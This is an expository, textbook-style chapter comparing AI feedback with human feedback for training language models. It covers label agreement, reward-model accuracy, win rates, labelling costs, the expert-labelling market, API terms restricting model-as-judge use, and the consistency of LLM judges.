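*Label agreement* is the share of response pairs on which the LLM judge and a human rater choose the same response. If the judge gives a soft label, such as 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second, it counts as choosing the first.

*Reward-model accuracy* is the share of held-out human comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the person chose.

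*Win rate* is how often people prefer the trained policy's responses to those of another policy. It is the only measure of the trained policy itself, and the most expensive, because it requires a complete training run and new human ratings.

Lee and colleagues measured all three in a study first released in 2023 and published in 2024. They used Google's PaLM 2 models, with the largest as the judge and the smallest as the starting point for every policy and reward model. They trained some models to summarise Reddit posts and others to be helpful or harmless assistants. For the assistants, they used conversations from Anthropic in which people had already chosen the better of two replies. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the judge's labels, then used each reward model to train a policy.

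For each of about 2,000 prompts, three human raters ranked the responses without knowing which kind of feedback had been used in training. They could not give ties. The table gives the win rates for summaries and helpful dialogue. SFT is the policy before reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
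| RLAIF over SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF over SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The "equal length" columns are estimates. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average summary from 132 characters to 164 with AI feedback and 161 with human feedback. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the chance of winning from the ratio of the two lengths, and used its value at a ratio of one. For summaries, the correction removes more than half of each policy's margin above 50%. It hardly changes the comparison between AI and human feedback, because both lengthened the summaries by about the same amount.

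For harmless dialogue, the raters marked each reply as harmless or harmful on its own, since many pairs were equally safe. They judged 64% of replies harmless from the SFT model, 76% from the model trained with human feedback and 88% from the model trained with AI feedback. After adjusting for length, the figures were 64%, 78% and 91%. This is the only task on which AI feedback clearly did better than human feedback. But the measure covers only harmlessness, and a policy that refused every request would score close to 100%, so the result doesn't establish that the RLAIF assistant was better overall.

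These ties do not rule out a real difference of several percentage points between human and AI feedback. Even if all 2,000 prompts had gone into a single comparison, the margin of error would have been about two points either way. Results also varied between rounds of ratings. The RLHF summaries beat the SFT model's 73% of the time here, or 61% at equal length, compared with 74% and 67% in a separate round for another experiment.

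Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, of human preferences collected at Stanford, but dropped it because neither kind of feedback improved the policy much once they had corrected for length. The three tasks they report are therefore ones on which human feedback was known to work. They also relied partly on a language model's comparisons to decide which saved version of each policy to evaluate, so AI feedback influenced the choice of RLHF policy as well.

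### Worse labels, similar policies

Human feedback tied with AI feedback on two of the three tasks and lost on the other, even though the reward model trained on human labels predicted people's choices better than the one trained on AI labels on all three. Its accuracy was 79.3% against 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% for helpfulness, and 72.1% against 69.7% for harmlessness.

Some of the gap comes from the test. The same pool of people supplied the training and test labels, so a reward model scored higher if it had learned their particular habits. Earlier models wrote the test pairs, so the test also doesn't measure how well the reward model scores new responses from a policy in training.

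The size of the judge had a large effect on how often it agreed with people. For summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on 78.0% of pairs, the middle one on 73.8% and the smallest on 62.7%. Lee and colleagues trained policies using the largest and the smallest as judges, and the judge's size had a small effect on the policy.

| Source of labels for summaries | Label agreement | Reward-model accuracy | Win rate over SFT | Win rate at equal length |
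|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |
| Largest PaLM 2 | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| Smallest PaLM 2 | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

A judge that did only moderately better than a coin toss produced a policy whose win rate was statistically indistinguishable from the large judge's.

This is less strange than it seems, because a reward model learns from many labels at once and random errors partly cancel. Let $g$ be the probability that a human rater prefers the first of two summaries, as in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026). Suppose a judge reverses the rater's verdict with probability $q$, whatever the pair. It then chooses the first summary with probability

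$$
g(1-q) + (1-g)\,q \;=\; \tfrac12 + (1-2q)\left(g-\tfrac12\right).
$$

As long as $q$ is below one half, the summary that most people prefer also gets most of the judge's labels. If 80% of people prefer the first summary, a judge with 78.0% agreement ($q = 0.22$) chooses it with probability 0.67, and the smaller judge, with 62.7% agreement ($q = 0.373$), chooses it with probability 0.58. The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to $1/(1-2q)^2$, so the smaller judge needs about five times as many. The dataset held 92,000 comparisons, which may have been plenty for both.

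Some of a real judge's errors come from bias, which more labels don't remove. Two judges with the same agreement rate can therefore produce quite different policies, depending on which pairs they get wrong.

In one of Lee's experiments, the less accurate reward model produced the policy that raters preferred. The researchers labelled the same summaries twice with the large judge, once with a bare instruction to pick the better summary and once with detailed criteria and a written rationale. The detailed prompt gave slightly better label agreement, 78.0% against 76.1%, but a less accurate reward model, 74.2% against 77.9%. Raters preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% at equal length. This is a single pair of policies, and Lee and colleagues warn against generalising from it, but it shows that choosing a reward model by accuracy can mean choosing the one that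 trains a worse policy.

### Reading an agreement figure

Lee and colleagues compared their judge's 78% agreement with human raters to the rate at which people agree with each other about such summaries, which Stiennon's team had found to be 73–77%. The comparison favors the judge, because its 78% covers only pairs on which the human rater was very sure of the choice. Figures like these have still encouraged the idea that language models judge as well as people or better.

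A more basic difficulty is that high agreement with people shows only that a judge tracks common opinion. Suppose again that 80% of people prefer the first summary. Two people picked at random will agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, while a judge that always chooses the majority's favourite will agree with a random person 80% of the time. The judge scores higher without having finer judgment, because it doesn't share people's individual quirks. Where the common opinion is wrong, a better judge would agree with people less often.

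Newer models have not improved agreement with people as much as their general progress might suggest. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, on 1,000 test examples from each of Lee's three tasks. When choosing between two responses, the model agreed with people 72.8% of the time on summaries, 68.1% on helpfulness and 60.3% on harmlessness. When the researchers had it score each response separately and compared the scores, agreement rose to 79.3%, 74.3% and 81.6%. The model and the human labels were the same in both cases, so the form of the question alone changed agreement on harmlessness by 21 points.

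The choice of data matters as much. For *TaP* (2025), a method of generating preference data, people and several language models compared 300 pairs of responses. Human raters agreed with one another close to 80% of the time and with the models roughly 80% to 90% of the time. The models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) found much lower agreement on Anthropic's dialogue data, where Qwen 3 14B, a mid-sized open model, matched only 47.2% of the human labels, slightly worse than guessing. The same model matched 71.2% of the UltraFeedback labels, which another language model had produced.

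In a recent study, Galatolo and Beloucif also trained good policies on weak labels. They used 500 human-labelled pairs to fit a simple classifier to a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a response. On the Anthropic data, this classifier agreed with people only 57–62% of the time, though people agreed with one another only about 63% of the time. They then trained policies on up to 50,000 further pairs labelled by the classifier. In most settings, these policies were competitive with ones trained on 50 to 100 times as many of the original labels. However, an LLM judge did the main evaluation, and the classifier is not itself an LLM judge, so the study supports the general point about noisy labels more than it supports RLAIF.

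### A judge no stronger than the policy

When a large model labels data for a small one, the small one may improve just because the labels transfer the large model's knowledge. Lee and colleagues ran two experiments in which this explanation is less plausible.

In the summarising run with the smallest PaLM 2 as judge, the judge and the policy were the same size, yet the policy's summaries still won 68% of the time against those from the policy before reinforcement learning. But they were different models. The judge had general training in following instructions, while the policy was trained to imitate Reddit users' summaries, so the judge's feedback may well have contained more information about good summaries than the policy's demonstrations did.

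The other used direct scoring, where the judge supplies the reward. For summaries, the small judge did better this way than through a reward model. The policy beat the SFT model 74% of the time (65% at equal length), and beat the policy from the same judge's reward model 60% of the time (56% at equal length). Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model goes out of date and also fails to capture some of the judge's preferences. On helpful dialogue, where the starting policy was also the judge, raters preferred the trained policy 66% of the time.

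That last result is self-improvement in the strict sense, which is possible because recognising a good answer can be easier than writing one. But the model gets no new information from outside, so the gains should eventually run out, and a single training run can't show how soon.

A test at Microsoft suggests that the gains from repeated self-judging can run out very soon. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on labels from GPT-4o mini, used its scores to clean up the labels, and trained a new reward model on the result. After five rounds of this without human input, accuracy had risen from 75.0% to 75.7% on Anthropic's dialogues and from 74.7% to 75.2% on Reddit summaries. The results are compatible with Lee's, because *RLTHF* recycled labels whereas Lee's policy learned from fresh attempts. Together, the two results suggest that repeated self-judging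 draws on what a model already knows, and that the gains shrink as that knowledge is used up.

### Better feedback or better demonstrations?

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), at Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute, raised the most serious challenge to the early successes of RLAIF in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They noticed that many open models had learned from demonstrations by GPT-3.5 and then from preference labels by GPT-4. Improvements in the second stage were credited to reinforcement learning, but they might have come from the switch to a stronger teacher model.

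They separated the two possibilities by training a range of open base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, on the same set of user instructions in four ways:

| | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations, then GPT-4's preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5 writes the demonstrations** | All prompts | 10% of prompts for demonstrations, 90% for labels |
| **GPT-4 writes the demonstrations** | All prompts | 10% of prompts for demonstrations, 90% for labels |

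The uneven split is fair to both methods because Sharma and colleagues had found that using all of the demonstrations instead of 10% added little. They scored the results with AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a language model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-3 model.

After fine-tuning on demonstrations from GPT-3.5, training on GPT-4's preference labels typically added more than ten points to the win rate. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every base model, and adding its preference labels after that helped little or not at all. The same was true when Claude, instead of GPT-4, supplied both the demonstrations and the labels.

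This result is persuasive because the test favoured the policies trained on preferences, and plain imitation still kept up with them. The model that supplied the preference labels also did the final scoring, with the same prompt, so those policies had in effect been trained for the test.

Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation using a toy problem with 100 possible responses. A strong teacher mostly gives responses around the 80th percentile of quality, and a weak student gives responses around the 40th. A student trained to copy 500,000 of the teacher's responses does better than one trained on comparisons of 500,000 pairs of its own responses. After feedback, the student's policy follows the earlier formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, so feedback can only multiply the probability a response already has. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies a response's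 odds by $e^{0.5/0.1} = e^5$, or about 148. A response the student gave once in a million attempts would then appear about once in 7,000. No such response appears in the student's pairs, so the reward model can't be relied on to score it highly.

The explanation fits the toy problem better than the experiment, where every pair contained one answer from the teacher. Another of their results fits it poorly. Training the weak Llama 7B on comparisons built from the stronger Mistral 7B's answers raised its win rate only from 45.0% to 47.6%, and training Mistral on comparisons built from Llama's answers lowered its win rate only from 71.1% to 68.5%. How much a model gained seemed to depend mostly on the model, and less on whose answers it saw.

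The study used no human raters and trained no policy on human labels, so it does not directly compare language-model feedback with human feedback. It trained the policy with DPO on a fixed set of pairs, so the policy never got feedback on new attempts, which might have given reinforcement learning an advantage. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers is also possible only for developers who have a stronger model to copy, which excludes whoever trains the strongest one.

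Sharma and colleagues caution against extending their result to human feedback. People often write short or careless demonstrations, especially in bulk, but prefer long, detailed answers when they compare them, so moving from human demonstrations to human judgments raises the standard. A language model writes about as well as it judges, or better, so moving from its demonstrations to its judgments may not raise the standard at all.

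Part of Lee's result may have the same problem. The summarising policy was first trained on summaries by Reddit users, and the large PaLM 2 could probably have written better ones than most of them did. Lee and colleagues didn't test a policy fine-tuned on the large model's own summaries, so the 71% win rate may overstate what reinforcement learning contributed. This doesn't affect the tie with human feedback, since both policies started from the same demonstrations. It also doesn't affect the helpful-dialogue run, in which the model judged its own responses and had no stronger model to learn from.

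### Comparisons since 2024

PaLM 2, the original GPT-4 and the first Claude are now several generations old. Today's judges and the policies they supervise are far more capable, so the numerical results behind Lee's tie and Sharma's null result cannot be assumed to hold for current models. The same experiments should be repeated on harder tasks, but very few have been. Lambert, writing in 2026, knows of no study of the balance between human and AI feedback across a broad range of tasks. Liu and colleagues, in a survey from the same year, still cite Lee's experiment for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback.

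Xu and colleagues made the most direct later comparison, using the same two datasets. They trained a small Qwen model with DPO on labels from either people or GPT-4o, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the trained models' responses with the SFT model's on 4,000 test prompts.

| Labels used for training | Win rate over SFT, dialogue | Win rate over SFT, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
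| GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Human labels, partly reversed by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The paper's main comparison uses the bottom row as its "human" result and concludes that AI labels fall short. Xu and colleagues made the labels for that row by training a reward model on all the human labels and reversing those that differed from its predictions, a quarter of them for dialogue and a fifth for summaries. GPT-4o's labels and the labels people actually gave performed almost equally. On dialogue, though, neither set improved the policy by more than a point, so the near-tie there is little evidence about either. Using a model to reverse some of the human labels produced the larger gain, which is another sign that matching people's recorded choices and training a good policy are separate goals.

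For mathematical reasoning, there is a comparison of reward models but not of policies trained on them. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from the developers of Qwen, compares reward models that check a solution step by step. One was trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples and another on 860,000 labelled by an LLM judge. They did about equally well at picking the best of several candidate solutions, averaging 64.9% and 65.3% over seven tests. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, the model trained on human labels did better despite having fewer of them. The model trained on the judge's labels rarely faulted a correct solution, but it located the mistake in only 44.0% of flawed solutions to the easiest problems and 22.3% for the hardest. Picking the best solution did not reveal this weakness, which could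 matter in reinforcement learning, where a policy gets rewarded for every faulty step the reward model misses.

On long, open-ended answers, the newer studies mostly compare one form of AI feedback with another. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 health questions, using rubrics as the reward. Language models wrote the rubrics, some with a reference answer and some without. The rubrics written without one produced weaker policies, whichever model wrote them. This result shows the value of expert knowledge in the reward, but it doesn't compare human with AI judgment, because a language model did all the grading.

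*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) did at least have people evaluate the final policy. Four LLM judges preferred it to the untrained model in 56.7% to 62.0% of comparisons. A majority of the human raters preferred it in 50.7%, preferred the untrained model in 8.7%, and called the rest ties. If ties are excluded, people favoured the trained policy by more than five to one, about as strongly as the LLM judges did, but people called ties more often. The raters were few and not experts, and the study did not include a policy trained on human feedback.

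For agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software or on the web, there seems to be no published experiment that trains one policy on people's judgments and another on a language model's and then has people compare the two. Developers may feel little need for one where a program can check whether the task was done. For agent work that a program can't check, such as whether a research report is sound, it remains unknown whether language-model feedback trains models as well as human feedback. The leading laboratories still pay for human preference data and, according to Lambert, treat it as a competitive advantage, which is indirect evidence that people still add something. Yet academic studies keep finding that AI labels do about as well, and the laboratories haven't published the comparisons that would explain why they still use human data.

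## Cost and time

A developer's budget for AI feedback depends on more than the price of one label (a single comparison of two responses), which is the figure advocates usually quote when they call it cheap. The supervision bill for a training run is the price of a label or score multiplied by the number the run uses, so a judge that costs a few cents a call can cost a million dollars in total. The price of reaching a given quality also includes the human work needed before anyone can rely on the judge. A developer who pays $3,000 for grading may have to pay almost ten times as much to find out whether the grades were right.

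### Six cents or sixty-seven

Lee and colleagues estimated the 2023 cost of labelling one pair of Reddit summaries. They based the language model's cost on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4, and the human cost on the midpoint of Google Cloud's labelling rates, which ranged from $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words.

| | Language model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Material to read | 830 tokens (instructions, post, both summaries) | 304 words (post, both summaries) |
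| Rate for reading | $0.03 per 1,000 tokens | about $0.11 per 50 words |
| Cost of reading | $0.0249 | $0.67 |
| Cost of a written rationale | $0.0037 (61 tokens at $0.06 per 1,000) | none |
| Times per pair | 2, with the order reversed | 1 |
| **Price of the label** | **$0.057** | **$0.67** |

The human label costs nearly 12 times as much. For all 92,000 comparisons in the dataset, the totals would be about $5,300 and $62,000.

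Lee and colleagues say that their estimate leaves out the cost of training the raters, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the judge. The estimate also uses the price of a model other than PaLM 2, which did the labelling in their experiments. And it counts the prompt once per ordering, although the judge reads it twice, once before writing the rationale and once after. A developer who pays full price for both readings spends $0.11 per label, so a human label costs only six times as much. A developer who runs the judge on its own machines can reuse most of the work from the first reading, which brings the cost back near six cents.

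The gap has since widened. Lambert's prices for 2026 are a dollar or more for a human judgement and less than a cent for a model's, a ratio of 100 or more. Lambert attributes this to the cost of human labour staying roughly constant while the price of a given level of model performance keeps falling. The tasks have probably also become longer and harder than comparing two short summaries, which raises the human price further. The one-cent figure is for GPT-4o, now an old model, and applies to a judge that answers briefly. At $5 per million output tokens, a judge that reasons before deciding costs more than a cent once it writes more than 2,000 tokens.

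### What an hour of human judgment costs

The price of a human label depends mostly on who makes it and how long it takes. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report from 2026, collected hourly rates for people who train AI models. They earn $31 on average, and $12 to $25 for simple tasks. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, pays $111 on average and advertises $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. Workers don't always get the advertised rate. One company offered at least €26 an hour for labelling in Swedish, but people in the industry reported pay as low as €3.

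At $31 an hour, the five seconds that Christiano's contractors needed to compare two video clips would cost about four cents, less than it cost to have Lee's language model judge a pair of summaries. A doctor paid $180 an hour earns $30 in the ten minutes it takes to compare two long medical answers. Mercor's contractors get 60–70% of what customers pay, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, so if the doctor gets two-thirds, the developer pays $45. A language model therefore saves the most money on judgments that need an expert, but a developer also has most reason to doubt the model on those judgments.

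### How a cheap call becomes a large bill

With direct scoring or a rubric, a developer pays the judge for every attempt instead of buying a fixed set of labels. Suppose a run uses $N$ prompts, with $G$ attempts at each and $S$ judge calls per attempt. If each call reads $t_{\text{in}}$ tokens and writes $t_{\text{out}}$, at prices $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ per token, then

$$
\text{bill} = N \times G \times S \times \left(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}\right).
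$$

The table shows this calculation for 40,000 prompts, about as many as Gunjal's medical and scientific datasets contain together. With 16 attempts at each prompt, a single pass produces 640,000 attempts. The token counts and prices are round numbers chosen for illustration. Reading costs $1 per million tokens and writing costs $5 per million.

| What the judge does | Calls per attempt | Price per call | Total calls | Bill |
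|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades a short answer on its whole rubric (2,000 tokens in, 500 out) | 1 | $0.0045 | 640,000 | $2,900 |
| The same, averaging three verdicts | 3 | $0.0045 | 1.9 million | $8,600 |
| The same, with a separate call for each of ten criteria | 30 | $0.0045 | 19.2 million | $86,000 |
| Grades the record of a long agent task (50,000 tokens in, 1,000 out), averaging three verdicts | 3 | $0.055 | 1.9 million | $106,000 |
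| The same, with a separate call for each of ten criteria | 30 | $0.055 | 19.2 million | $1,060,000 |

The bottom figure is about twice the price of a small contract for human preference data, which Lambert puts at roughly $500,000. The thirty calls for one attempt all repeat the same record, and providers often charge less for text a model has just read, so careful engineering could cut the cost a good deal. Extra passes over the prompts and failed runs would raise it. No developer seems to have published what it spent on the judge for a whole training run, so the real costs are guesswork.

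Paying for more model calls doesn't always improve the judgments. Lee and colleagues had their judge write 16 rationales for each ordering of a pair and averaged the results, which took 32 verdicts per pair instead of two. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed in the rationales.

A reward model saves calls because the judge labels data only once, before the run. Labeling 92,000 pairs in both orders takes 184,000 calls. The reward model then scores every attempt in the run, and the developer pays only to run it. A judge that scores every attempt directly, with one call per attempt and 16 attempts per prompt, reaches 184,000 calls after 11,500 prompts. In shorter runs, direct scoring takes fewer calls, and the developer doesn't have to train a reward model. In the 40,000-prompt run, the reward model saves 71% of the calls,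 or 99% if direct scoring takes thirty calls per attempt.

The saving grows if the developer uses the same reward model for several runs, but it shrinks if the model goes out of date and needs new labels. Labelling 10,000 new pairs on each of four occasions during the run would add 80,000 verdicts, for a total of 264,000, which is still well under half of what direct scoring would take. So the cheapest arrangement for a long run is often to have an expensive judge label a sample of attempts now and then and a small reward model score the rest.

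### Six weeks or an afternoon

*Preference Data*, another chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, describes how a developer buys human labels. The developer first finds a vendor, though vendors favour large or famous customers, and then agrees detailed instructions with it. For work in demand, such as mathematics and coding, the developer has to book raters weeks ahead. A typical contract lasts six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Developers expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches, while raters are still learning what the customer wants. They hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that never went into a final model.

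Very little of that time is spent reading, and the rest goes to recruiting, instructing and correcting people. If each of the 92,000 comparisons takes five minutes, reading them all takes about 7,700 hours, which 200 full-time raters could finish in a week. A model judge that needs five seconds per verdict would take almost 11 days to give 184,000 verdicts one at a time, or about two and a half hours with a hundred running at once. A developer who finds that the model's instructions were wrong can change them and start again the same afternoon, whereas human raters might already have worked through a week's batch.

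Speed matters mainly because labels go out of date as the policy changes. Lambert writes that they work best on responses from the model being trained or a closely related one, which is hard to arrange with human raters. By the last weeks of a contract, raters may be comparing responses from a version of the model that the developer no longer trusts, and the developer can't easily postpone the work because the vendor has planned its workforce weeks or months ahead. Llama 2's weekly rounds of labelling show that people can keep up with a policy if the developer organises training around them. Lambert also says that the need for fresh labels is not well documented, so nobody yet knows how much less useful a label is after a week.

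People are too slow to provide rewards directly during training. Suppose a run makes 1,000 updates to the policy and each has to wait for scores. A language model judge that takes ten seconds per update would add less than three hours to the run, while raters who return their scores the next day would add 1,000 days. Human judgments can guide training at the faster pace only through a reward model trained on them.

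### The human work that remains

Some of a judge's labels are wrong, so a fair comparison has to account for how many of its labels are needed to replace one human label. If the errors are purely random, that number is $1/(1-2q)^2$, where $q$ is the judge's error rate. This is the same formula used to compare Lee's small and large judges. For the large judge, $q = 0.22$, so replacing one human label takes 3.2 of the judge's labels.

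At Lee's prices those 3.2 labels cost $0.18, about a quarter of the human price. At Lambert's they cost at most about three cents, compared with a dollar or more for a human label. Noise therefore reduces the saving only slightly. Bias can cost more, because finding it usually means paying people to look for it.

How much work people have to do depends on the task. A constitution is short and people write it once, but developers usually have a new rubric written for each prompt. Lambert notes that this becomes expensive even when a language model writes the rubrics. Some developers therefore start from one general rubric for a whole field and let the supervising model fill in the details for each prompt.

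Reference answers can cost far more than the grading they support. At Mercor's average pay of $111 an hour, with two-thirds of the price going to the expert, a customer pays about $167 an hour. A reference answer that takes half an hour to write therefore costs about $83. For 40,000 prompts that comes to $3.3 million, more than a thousand times the smallest judge bill in the table. This is presumably why developers have stronger models write some of the references, even though mistakes in them can pass into the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found that policies were weaker when trained with rubrics written without references.

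People also have to check the judge's grades. If experts spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 graded answers, the check costs about $28,000, almost ten times the $2,900 cost of the grades themselves. A long run needs more than one check, because the policy's later attempts may contain errors that its early ones didn't. A developer can use the judge's own verdicts to reduce the number of human labels needed, but there is a proven limit to this reduction.

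Some tasks take little expertise to supervise. Almost anyone can check a short summary, and labelling for one household-robot experiment cost about $20. For these tasks, the low price of a language-model judge is close to the whole cost of supervision. In medicine or law, a judge saves money mainly on repeated grading. The developer still pays experts to specify what a good answer contains and to test whether the judge can recognise one.

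If a developer already has plenty of human labels, adding cheap AI labels may not help. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on human and AI labels together. The resulting policy beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. They suggest using AI feedback first and then collecting human preferences on the improved policy's responses, but they did not test this. Lambert similarly advises newcomers to begin with AI feedback and expect to add human feedback as the operation grows.

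### The market for human experts

The growth of Mercor, which sells human supervision, suggests that language models have not made such supervision unnecessary. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company's annualised revenue, a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million that September. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that build the large general-purpose models. By summer the annualised figure had reached $2 billion. In November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that investors had valued the company at $20 billion.

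Its competitors have grown too. Handshake began as a job site for college graduates and only recently started selling AI training. The Information puts Handshake's annualised revenue from that work at nearly $1 billion in 2026, up from at most $10 million a year earlier. Surge AI, which supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, has passed $1 billion in revenue, according to Dagens PS.

These figures overstate the growth in demand. Most of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. Some of its growth may also have come from customers who reportedly left another supplier, Scale AI, after Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. The totals also include revenue from testing finished models and from other work besides training feedback. None of the companies has published a breakdown, so the totals don't show whether developers buy more or fewer simple preference labels than they used to.

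Still, developers with the strongest judge models are spending more on people, though for a different kind of work. Mercor's experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems that are hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answers. Lambert says that human data now goes largely into prompts and tasks at the edge of what models can do. Doctors earn around ten times as much as people who do simple tasks, which fits this account.

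Even that work can lose its value quickly. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge AI, said he wrote problems that no model was expected to solve for two years, then saw the latest ChatGPT answer them within half an hour. Mercor itself is investing in an alternative to human judgment. In 2026 it bought Deeptune, which builds copies of business software where agents can practise and a program can sometimes check whether they have done the task.

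### Whose model may do the grading

Developers may be barred from using a model as a supervisor whatever the price of a call, because the leading providers all restrict the use of their models to train others. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid the use of its services to train competing models, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contain a similar ban.

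A judge model's grades are output, and rewards based on them shape the policy, so these bans appear to cover grading as well as copying. OpenAI makes an exception for models whose main purpose is to classify or organise data, as long as the customer does not distribute or sell them. A reward model kept in-house might qualify, since it sorts good responses from bad. But if the customer then used the reward model to train a rival chatbot, the judge's output would still have helped to develop a competing model. OpenAI also lets customers use output to fine-tune OpenAI models through its own service.

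Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, a help page for customers, is more specific but less consistent. It permits training tools for summarisation, sentiment analysis and search, provided they don't compete with Anthropic's models, but rules out training general-purpose chatbots and "using Outputs as training targets for models". A company seems to be allowed to use Claude to grade a summariser for its own documents. It is unclear whether a numerical grade counts as a training target, so a cautious company would ask for written permission.

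Under these rules, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can use their own best models as judges and pay only for the computing. A smaller company that wants to build a general assistant can't use those models without restriction, whatever it pays. It can hire people or, if the licence permits, use a model whose weights it can download.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the results. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek and alleged that their uses included grading against rubrics, with Claude serving as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, account data and, in some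 cases, information from other companies, but it did not publish the records.

Even if DeepSeek had used all 150,000 exchanges for grading, they would have covered only one pass over about 9,400 prompts at 16 attempts each, too few for a long run with direct scoring. But they would have been enough to label 75,000 pairs in both orders, not far short of the 92,000 on which Lee and colleagues trained a reward model. A reward model trained on a modest number of calls to a strong judge can supply the reward for a much longer run, which makes this use of the judge hard for its provider to notice.

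The case doesn't settle whether an ordinary customer may use Claude as a grader, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China and so, by Anthropic's account, the three developers were breaking its rules by using Claude at all. In a lecture on synthetic data, Lambert warns against reacting too quickly to what the leading laboratories say about distillation, because hasty rules could harm the wider field. Lambert also notes in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods* that closed models have stopped returning their full reasoning, which has pushed developers toward open models as teachers.

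## Consistency and correctness

Advocates of AI feedback say language models judge more consistently than people. Consistency can mean several things, and researchers test each by changing something that should not affect the verdict.

| Kind of consistency | What the researcher changes | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing: the same judge sees the same prompt again | Share of repeats with the same verdict (test–retest) |
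| Order | Which response comes first | Share of pairs on which the judge switches to the other response (flip rate) |
| Wording | The instruction, but not its meaning | Share of items with the same verdict under both wordings |
| Between judges | The judge or rater | Share of items on which two judges or raters agree |

None of these tests checks whether the verdict is right. *Correctness* means agreement with a standard that doesn't depend on the judge, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem. A judge that always picks the first response gives the same verdict on every run but is right only about half the time. A judge can also be accurate without being consistent. If it misses a random 10% of items on each run, two runs agree on only 82% of items ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), but the majority verdict of five runs is right 99% of the time.

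Raw agreement rates look better than they are, because two raters who toss coins agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If two raters agree on a share $a$ of items and would agree on a share $c$ by chance, then

$$
\kappa = \frac{a-c}{1-c}.
$$

With two equally common verdicts, $c$ is one half, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of model answers that experts had compared. Even the best judges agreed with the experts on about 85% of pairs but had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.5. That correction explains only part of the gap. MT-Bench allows three verdicts, including a tie, and if all three were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The 85% also leaves out pairs that people called ties, while the kappa apparently includes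 them.

### Repeating the question

At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose its most probable token and so repeat its verdict exactly. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested this by having four judges on Google's cloud service make the same comparisons ten times each. On one benchmark, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed on 0.13% of comparisons and two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.9%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rate was between 5% and 10%. Ayyagari suspects the cause is small rounding differences that arise when a server handles many customers' requests together, but did not test this.

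A developer needs few extra labels to make up for this much noise. Gemini changed its verdict on about an eighth of the comparisons, and these were presumably close calls. If two runs differ with probability $f$, and the differences are random, the earlier formula for the number of noisy labels needed becomes $1/(1-2f)$. At a rate of 5%, a developer needs about 11% more labels.

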